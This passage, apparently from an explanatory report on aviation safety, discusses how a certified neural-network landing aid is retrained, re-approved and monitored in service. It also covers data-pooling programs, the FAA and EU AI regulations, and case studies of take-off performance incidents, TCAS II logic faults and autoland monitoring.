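Retraining changes the network's weights, so it can also make the aid worse on other approaches. The repair prevents nine large errors a month at this airline. If the rate of large errors on the other 5,960 approaches rose by 0.15 percentage points, the airline would have about nine new ones. Even with this increase, a test on 500 independent ordinary approaches would have a 45% chance of showing no large errors, and a test on 2,000 would have a 4% chance. The engineers can learn more from the same recordings by running both versions of the network on them and examining every approach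 on which the estimates differ noticeably, even if neither error is large.

The new model needs re-approval because it changes an approved design. Under Part 21, EASA normally has to approve a major change, while an approved design organisation may approve a minor one itself. A retrained model whose outputs a pilot follows would probably count as major. The manufacturer submits the test results, the revised description of the ODD and an updated safety assessment. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explained that its proposed rules would not let models learn during operations and would require manufacturers to introduce model updates through controlled and documented changes. An airline therefore could not retrain the aid on its own images.

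**Fleet update.** If EASA has issued a directive, the directive sets the deadline for installing the new version. Otherwise each airline decides when to install it, and both versions may stay in service for years, as happened after engineers revised the logic of airliners' collision-avoidance systems. The airline lifts the interim limit only for updated aircraft and keeps separate counts for the two versions.

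The old version failed on nine of 12 wet approaches to this runway. If the new one were no better, the chance of three wet approaches without an error would be 0.25³, or 1.6%. Three such approaches would be good evidence that the repair has some effect, but error-free dry approaches would be very weak evidence. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate on wet approaches is below 1%, the airline would need about 300 of them without an error. That would take 25 months at 12 a month, or about ten weeks if the other operators' 120 wet approaches a month were included.

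### Pooling data across airlines

The FAA's Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS) and EASA's Data4Safety already combine data from many airlines. ASIAS receives flight data and voluntary safety reports from US airlines, and the non-profit MITRE Corporation analyses them. In the original design, each airline kept its flight data on a server at its own site, and MITRE queried the servers. Participants can compare their own rates with industry totals but cannot see the figures of any other named airline. Data4Safety brings together European airlines, manufacturers, authorities and pilots' representatives, and combines flight data with other sources, such as safety reports and weather. In both programs, agreements among the participants limit who may see the data and for what purpose.

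Pooling data can reveal a fault that no participant would investigate alone. Suppose 12 airlines each make four approaches a month to the resurfaced runway, and each typically sees one large error. An airline that investigates only after three errors would not investigate. The pooled data would contain about 11 errors in 48 approaches, compared with the 0.005 errors predicted by the safety assessment.

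De-identified totals like these are enough to locate the fault but not to debug the model. Eleven errors on one runway could come from glare, new asphalt or a bad survey. The table shows what the manufacturer could do with increasingly detailed data.

| What airlines share | What the manufacturer can do | What it reveals about crews |
|---|---|---|
| Totals by runway, month, weather and software version | Locate the fault, estimate its rate, check the repair | Little, if each group contains many flights |
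| Numerical records without dates or flight numbers | See how the error develops during an approach | How one crew flew, and perhaps who they were |
| Camera images and the model's other inputs | Reproduce the error, find its cause, retrain | Usually which flight it was |

Even the totals can fail to reveal the problem if the program withholds small groups to protect crews. If it withheld every group of fewer than 20 flights, the table would omit the 14 or so wet approaches in a month, which are the ones on which the aid fails. The program could combine several months of data, but the warning would then come later. It would also have to add the landing aid's outputs to the parameters it collects, since programs built around conventional flight data do not need them.

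It would be sensible to use the pool to find the runway, then ask the airlines concerned for a few dozen images under their contracts with the manufacturer. The manufacturer could instead send its test software to the airlines, much as MITRE sent queries to their servers, and receive only the results. This would protect the images and work well for comparing two model versions. It would be less useful for finding an unknown cause, because an engineer who has never seen the new asphalt may not think to test for it.

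Pilots may object to the manufacturer's use of pooled data even if nobody can identify them. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, told Halldale that manufacturers must not aggregate pilot-derived data for commercial use. It wants pilots to consent collectively and share in the commercial benefit, and any use of the data to stay within the scope of the system originally certified. Repairing the landing aid seems to meet the last condition, but training a new product on the same images would not. The two uses are hard to separate in practice, because the manufacturer will also sell the repaired model to new customers. The agreement could allow retraining for faults found in service and require fresh consent for a new function.

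### The American roadmap and the EU's AI Act

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024, separates "learned" AI, which is fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The landing aid is learned AI. The FAA would assess it before it enters service and then monitor it under the aircraft's continuous operational safety program, the American counterpart of the Part 21 process. A designer may use data from service to train an improved version, but each new version must go through safety assurance, which limits how often the designer can update the model.

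Under the roadmap, the designer is responsible for considering the conditions the system will meet throughout its life. If conditions later move outside that range, the FAA would handle the change as it does for traditionally designed systems. This avoids a separate bureaucracy for AI but leaves open how anyone would notice the change. In the case of the resurfaced runway, there was no broken part to report. EASA's objectives are more specific on this point and call for the applicant to choose the data, metrics and thresholds in advance. The roadmap is a plan rather than a set of requirements, and the FAA expected to develop its guidance gradually, starting with less critical functions.

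Article 72 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime. The article does not apply directly to the landing aid, because the Act leaves aircraft and their equipment mostly to aviation safety law. Article 108 amends that law so that the European Commission must take the requirements in the Act's Chapter III, Section 2 into account when it makes rules for AI safety components in aviation.

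Article 72 lies outside that section, but two articles inside it refer to post-market monitoring. Article 9 requires a risk management process that evaluates the monitoring results, and Article 12 requires automatic logs that support the monitoring. EASA based its first rule proposal on this section and told Halldale that organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. The aviation rules would therefore contain much of what Article 72 requires elsewhere.

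The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed the dates in July 2026. Articles 102 to 110 of the Act, which include the aviation amendment, have applied since 27 July 2026. The Act's requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. The landing aid's manufacturer will have to follow the aviation rules once they exist, so the 2028 date is not a direct deadline for it.

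The new regulation also narrows the term "safety component". A system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and a system intended solely for user assistance or convenience does not qualify. A manufacturer might therefore present the landing aid as a convenience to stay outside Article 108. The manufacturer's Part 21 duties would not change, since they do not depend on how the AI Act classifies the aid.

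The comment period on EASA's first proposal closed in March 2026, according to AVweb. Until the resulting rules apply, a European manufacturer's binding duties to monitor the landing aid come from Part 21 and any conditions EASA attaches to the aid's approval.

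## What routine monitoring has found and missed

An airline that starts flight data monitoring (FDM) can soon count fast approaches and steep descents, and these counts often fall over the following years. It is harder to show that the monitoring caused the decline, and harder still to show that it prevented an accident.

### Feedback to Learjet crews

Lowe, Pfleiderer and Chidester (2012), in *Perceptions and Efficacy of Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Programs*, studied an FAA-operated fleet of Learjet 60 business jets. The fleet made 5,194 flights between July 2006 and November 2010, about 98 a month. The program monitored some 53 kinds of event, from which they chose two common ones whose definitions had stayed the same: a high rate of descent between 400 and 1,200 feet above the ground, and high speed below 10,000 feet.

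Roughly every quarter, the operator sent its pilots a report that described recent exceedances, explained the risk and suggested how to avoid it, without naming anyone. The researchers tested whether the monthly exceedance rate fell after each report that mentioned one of the two events, and stayed lower. They could not simply compare the months before and after, because both rates were falling throughout the period. For the speed event, they fitted this time series model:

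rate in month t = Σ βᵢ × sᵢ(t) + n(t), where

n(t) − n(t−1) = φ × (n(t−1) − n(t−2)) + random error.

The step sᵢ is 0 before report i and 1 afterwards, so βᵢ is the report's lasting effect. The term n(t) is the rate without the reports. The model for descent rate is similar but allows for a trend that changes over time.

The researchers estimated 20 effects, 11 for descent rate and nine for speed. Fifteen were reductions, and seven of these were statistically significant at about the 5% level. None of the five increases was significant. If the reports had no effect, about one of the 20 estimates should be significant, in either direction, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the seven significant reductions.

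The evidence is still weaker than it looks. In both series, the largest reduction followed the report of 1 September 2006, when the researchers had only two earlier months for comparison. They kept the monthly rates confidential, so readers cannot tell how much exceedances fell.

The timing of the reports is another problem, because they highlighted events that had become more common in the previous quarter. Suppose the true rate is constant at one event in ten flights, or about 29 a quarter. The worst of four quarters will average about 35 events, and the quarter after it about 29. A report sent after the worst quarter would therefore appear to cut exceedances by 16% even if it had no effect. The model adjusts for some of this drop, but it may not remove all of it with so few months of data.

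Without a control group, the researchers also could not separate the effect of feedback from that of simultaneous changes, such as new training or different destinations. The steady decline might have come from pilots knowing they were monitored. An operator with several bases could test the effect of feedback by sending each report to half of them immediately and to the other half three months later. If exceedances fell first at the bases that received the reports early, feedback would be the likely cause.

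In early 2010, 83 of the operator's roughly 180 pilots answered a survey about the program. Most expected it to improve safety, but 46% worried that the data would be used for discipline and 45% worried that it would be used for enforcement, a use that federal rules largely forbid. These worries persisted even though the operator had gone four years without naming pilots in its reports. Such fears matter because crews who expect punishment tend to say less about what happened, as they did at Shanghai Airlines.

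### Fewer exceedances and fewer accidents

Smaller trials have also reported improvements. Lacagnina (2007), in *C-FOQA takes root*, described a corporate-jet trial in which most of the operators that signed up dropped out, leaving two companies with three monitored aircraft. One company found unstable approaches in its first quarterly report, discussed them with its pilots and adjusted their training. Later reports showed none. The article does not give the number of approaches, and in so small a fleet a count of zero can easily be luck. If a company makes 50 approaches a quarter and each has a 4% chance of being unstable, about one quarter in eight will have no unstable approaches.

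These studies counted exceedances. An effect on accidents would take an airline much longer to detect. According to figures in Flight Safety Foundation's 2004 digest, scheduled US airlines had 0.313 accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 2003. At that rate, an airline with 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have about 0.94 accidents a year. If FDM prevented a quarter of them, the airline would need more than 200 years of data from before the program and another 200 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

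Pooling 100 such airlines would cut this to a little over two years on each side, but the comparison would still be difficult. In 2010, carriers with approved programs operated most US airline flights, but only 17% of the smaller carriers had one. A difference in accident rates could therefore reflect size, aircraft or training. Elsewhere, the ICAO standard has applied to large aircraft since 2005, so there are few large airlines without FDM to compare with.

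No study seems to have overcome these problems and linked FDM to fewer accidents, though it is reasonable to believe that fewer unstable approaches mean fewer overruns. The usual evidence is testimony. For instance, an ICAO official told the Foundation that airlines with long experience of FDM considered it the best safety program they had ever had.

### Long take-offs at Bogotá

On 11 March 2017, an Air France Airbus A340 with 281 people on board took off from a 3,800-metre runway at Bogotá. Its wheels left the ground 140 metres before the end of the runway. It crossed the end at six feet and cleared an antenna beyond it by 12 feet. The aircraft needed 4,305 metres to reach 35 feet, whereas the certified performance model predicted 3,318 metres, or 3,881 with regulatory safety margins.

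In *Serious incident to the AIRBUS A340-313E registered F-GLZU* (2019), France's accident investigation authority, the BEA, found that the aircraft had accelerated normally but the captain had raised its nose too slowly. The certified model assumed a rotation rate of 3.1 degrees a second after the first moments. Air France and Lufthansa crews averaged about 1.8 across many flights, which lengthened the take-off by about 300 metres.

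The pilots were largely following the manual, which recommended pulling the sidestick back about two-thirds of the way. In the conditions that day, that input would have used up 67% of the safety margin. The test flight that best matched the certified model began with the stick 94% of the way back.

Air France's recordings contained the data needed to detect long take-offs on the A340, but the airline's software did not check for them. EOFDM, the European operators' forum, had recommended indicators for long take-offs in 2014, and Air France was testing some on other fleets. In 2015, after an inspector noticed a slow rotation on an Airbus A320, the airline measured rotation rates on 6,400 A320-family flights. The average was correct, and nobody repeated the measurement for the A340.

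None of the 13 safety reports that pilots had filed about the route since 2007 mentioned a long take-off either. After the incident, most of the crews who spoke informally said they knew the A340's take-offs from Bogotá were long. They may have thought this was normal for a heavy aircraft at a high-altitude airport.

Others had already measured the slow rotation. Lufthansa had studied it after an incident in 2004 and several later long take-offs. Airbus had presented the gap between the certified and actual rotation rates at a conference in 2003, but the talk was about the risk of the tail striking the runway and did not stress the effect on take-off distance. Part 21 already obliges manufacturers to analyse service data, yet the importance of the figures Airbus had went unrecognised for more than a decade.

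When Air France applied its new algorithms to about 2,400 stored take-offs, it found that in nearly 30% of the A340 take-offs from Bogotá, the aircraft had left the ground in the last 500 metres of runway. It also found another long take-off that April, in which the aircraft lifted off 100 metres from the end.

The airline began calculating take-offs from Bogotá as if the runway were 200 metres shorter, and later 380 metres shorter, and retrained its A340 pilots. On about 600 flights afterwards, the average rotation rate was 2.2 degrees a second, up from 1.8. The standard deviation between individual take-offs had been 0.36, so the change is more than 20 standard errors if the flights are treated as independent. There was no control group here either, but the average had been about the same since the early 2000s, so the training is a much more convincing explanation than if the rate had already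 been rising. The new average was still well below the certified rate of 3.1.

This was a false design assumption. A landing aid would have a similar problem if it were approved on the assumption that one approach in twenty would be to a wet runway, when in service two in five are. An airline could detect either error with a few measurements from each flight, provided somebody compares them with the figure used for approval.

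### Too little thrust at Kuusamo

On 1 December 2021, a Boeing 737-800 without passengers took off from a snowy runway at Kuusamo in Finland with its engines at 70% instead of the required 89%. At the start of the takeoff run, the engines produced 53% of the expected thrust. The aircraft left the ground with 400 metres of runway remaining, and the pilots did not increase thrust until they were 250 feet up. If an engine had failed near the speed at which the crew was committed to taking off, the aircraft would have run off the end of the runway at 115 knots.

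*Boeing 737-800, G-JZHL* (2022), a report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, covers a take-off performance incident that the crew reported themselves. It lists 32 take-off performance incidents worldwide in just under five years and finds that airlines often reported those in UK airspace late or not at all. Pilots are poor at sensing slow acceleration and may not notice an incident, so flight data monitoring software should be a useful second source of reports.

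In 2016, EASA recommended that airlines monitor take-off performance. But in an EOFDM survey in early 2022, only one of 19 respondents had an algorithm for one of the key warning signs. The suggested reasons were small monitoring teams, incompatible computer systems and the difficulty of programming the more complicated algorithms.

A simple check on acceleration would have detected the problem with the Kuusamo take-off. At 80 knots, the aircraft was gaining 2.25 knots a second. The investigators compared this with 73,669 other Boeing 737-800 take-offs, in which the median was 4.1 and the lowest 3.0. An alert for anything below 2.7 knots a second would have flagged the Kuusamo take-off and none of the others. It would have missed the take-off at Bogotá, where the aircraft accelerated normally until the captain began to raise the nose. Measuring how much runway was left at lift-off would have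 revealed both problems.

The operator also searched its older data for the mistake that started the incident. The co-pilot had braked too lightly while running up the engines, so the aircraft began to roll, and in his surprise he never set take-off thrust. The search found two earlier run-ups in which the brake pressure was probably too low. Nobody had looked for such cases before, but the operator now checks for them routinely.

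The investigators recommended that British airlines adopt EOFDM's take-off algorithms. They also wanted regulators to develop standards for an on-board system that could warn a crew of slow acceleration in time to stop. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's response, in *AAIB Report Boeing 737-800, G-JZHL*, refers to a joint working group of the European and American standards bodies, EUROCAE and RTCA.

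EASA cites both incidents in explaining its 2025 decision, and it now lists the gap between certified and actual take-off performance as a separate safety issue. The decision takes effect more than 13 years after EOFDM first published advice on monitoring slow rotations. An airline that waits for an incident or a rule before adding an algorithm may therefore miss a known hazard for years, even when its recorders capture the evidence on every flight.

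### Collision avoidance: faults in logic and wording

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS II) is a closer parallel to a learned function, because monitoring exposed faults in the equipment as well as in crews' responses. TCAS II tracks the transponders of nearby aircraft. If two aircraft are on course to collide, it gives each crew an instruction called a resolution advisory, normally telling one to climb and the other to descend. If one crew does the opposite of its instruction, the system should reverse both instructions.

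TCAS II version 7.0, which became mandatory in Europe in 2000, could reverse its advice too late or not at all. Suppose TCAS II tells one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew follows a controller's instruction to descend. Both aircraft then descend at nearly the same height. *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a pilot briefing from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, explains that the reversal logic failed when the aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically. It names the flaw as a contributory factor in a near-collision over Yaizu, Japan, in 2001 and in the collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, which killed 71 people.

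According to EUROCONTROL's *SIR Final Report* (2004), engineers had developed a correction in 2000, before either event. Monitoring then helped show that the problem occurred in practice. By about 2006, researchers knew of 12 incidents, most of them found by a monitoring program that was searching for them. FlightGlobal reported that a EUROCONTROL project had identified eight cases in Europe over five years, in addition to Überlingen.

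No airline could have seen this pattern from its own flights alone. European airspace handled roughly ten million flights a year at the time. There were eight known cases in five years, each involving two flights, so an airline making 73,000 flights a year would be involved in one about every 40 years.

The other problem was with the advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which told pilots to climb or descend more slowly. EUROCONTROL's ACAS II Bulletin reported as many as 23 cases a year in which pilots increased their vertical speed instead. Version 7.0 had introduced this wording to fix a similar fault, so the correction needed monitoring as much as the original design did. The previous version announced "Reduce climb, reduce climb", and some crews seem to have missed the first word and heard an instruction to climb.

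Counting wrong responses did not show why they occurred. In a comment to EASA, a defender of Boeing's cockpit design attributed them to showing the advisory only on the vertical speed indicator, and knew of no similar problem in aircraft that also showed it on the main flight display. If this was right, changing the display would have helped more than changing the advisory's wording. An analyst could have tested this by comparing error rates between the two kinds of cockpit, given enough advisories from each.

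EUROCONTROL first estimated that the two problems together would cause one collision in Europe every three years, and later recalculated the risk using British and French data. Its 2010 study gives a collision probability of 9.8 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, about ten times the tolerable rate for a catastrophe caused by equipment. Researchers combined the frequency of the two problems with a model of how aircraft encounter each other, because they could not estimate the risk by counting collisions.

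Version 7.1 corrects the reversal logic and, according to an FAA booklet, replaces the confusing advisory with "Level off, level off". MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluated the new logic on more than eight million simulated encounters between pairs of aircraft. The table shows how long the correction took.

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Version 7.0 becomes mandatory in Europe, and engineers develop a correction to its reversal logic |
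| 2002 | Two aircraft with TCAS II collide over Überlingen |
| 2008 | RTCA and EUROCAE approve the standard for version 7.1 |
| 2012 | Version 7.1 becomes mandatory in Europe for new aircraft |
| 2015 | It becomes mandatory in Europe for older aircraft too |

Once the standard was ready, the remaining delay depended on how fast airlines installed it. EUROCONTROL's *Decision criteria for regulatory measures on TCAS II version 7.1* (2008) compared the collision risk under 15 schedules, including a "late rush" in which most airlines waited until just before the deadline. AeroSafety World's *Upgrading TCAS* (2008) summarised the project's case for adopting both changes quickly, but the last deadline was still seven years away.

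### Automatic landings

Many airliners can land themselves. The autopilot follows a radio beam to the runway and raises the nose just before touchdown to slow the descent, using a radio altimeter to measure height. An airline needs its aviation authority's approval to land this way in fog, and it must keep checking that its aircraft land properly. Crews make automatic landings in good weather too, and report the results. The airline can also get the touchdown point and rate of descent from its flight data.

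European guidance has traditionally counted an automatic landing as successful only if the aircraft touches down between 60 and 900 metres from the start of the runway, with its outer wheels inside the touchdown zone lights. The rate of descent and bank angle must not be excessive, and no relevant system may fail. A smooth landing at 950 metres therefore counts as a failure, even with two kilometres of runway left.

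The crew normally records a failure in the aircraft's technical log. If the aircraft may be at fault, the airline stops using it for low-visibility landings until mechanics have fixed the problem or shown that the system works. The checks may include a successful automatic landing in clear weather.

The cause may also be outside the aircraft. In good weather, controllers do not always keep vehicles and other aircraft away from the antennas, and large metal objects there can bend the radio beam. The airline therefore sorts failures by aircraft and by runway. If each of its 50 aircraft makes one automatic landing a month and 2% of landings fail, each aircraft will average 0.24 failures a year. The chance that at least one aircraft in the fleet has three or more in a year is about 7%, so three on the same aircraft are a good reason to inspect it. If all three were at the same airport, it is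 better to check the runway first.

An airline could score every approach with the landing aid as a success or a failure in the same way, but it would have to respond differently. Removing one aircraft from service helps if its camera is dirty, but if the model is wrong, the airline has to restrict the aid across the fleet.

### How a learned function differs

Engineers can investigate a failure most easily when they know what the system should have done, can find out what it did, and can trace the difference to a cause. The landing aid compares with the two conventional systems as follows.

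| | Automatic landing | TCAS II | Landing aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is correct behaviour specified? | Yes, by limits on the landing | Yes, by written logic | Only the permitted position error, not how to recognise a runway |
| Is the truth known afterwards? | Yes, the touchdown point | Yes, if there are records of both aircraft | Yes, if the aircraft's position can be reconstructed |
| Can engineers trace the cause? | Usually, to a component, the beam or the weather | Yes, by replaying the encounter through the logic | Partly, by replaying images and altering them |

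In the vertical chase, TCAS II did what its specification required, so a compliance check would not have found the fault. Researchers found it by asking whether the aircraft had actually moved apart. Engineers who monitor the landing aid should likewise compare its estimates with the aircraft's true position, as well as checking that the frozen model still produces the outputs it produced at approval.

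It is much harder to verify the output of a camera-based system that warns pilots of other traffic, like the one Daedalean hoped to certify. If the system misses a glider without a transponder and the pilot does not see it either, there may be no record of the glider. The monitoring data would contain the system's false alarms, which pilots notice, but few of its misses. An airline could then conclude that the system was too sensitive when it was actually missing too much traffic.

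Engineers can find the cause of a TCAS II failure by replaying the encounter and seeing which condition in the logic prevented the reversal. For the landing aid, they can edit saved images to find what misled the network, as at the resurfaced runway, but this does not identify a faulty line of code to rewrite.

Testing a correction is also easier for TCAS II than for the landing aid. A few dozen numbers can describe an encounter between two aircraft, including their positions, speeds and the pilots' reaction times, so a laboratory can simulate millions of encounters realistically. An image contains millions of numbers, and a simulated wet runway may lack the reflection that caused the error. The landing aid's engineers therefore depend more on images saved from real flights to find faults and test corrections.
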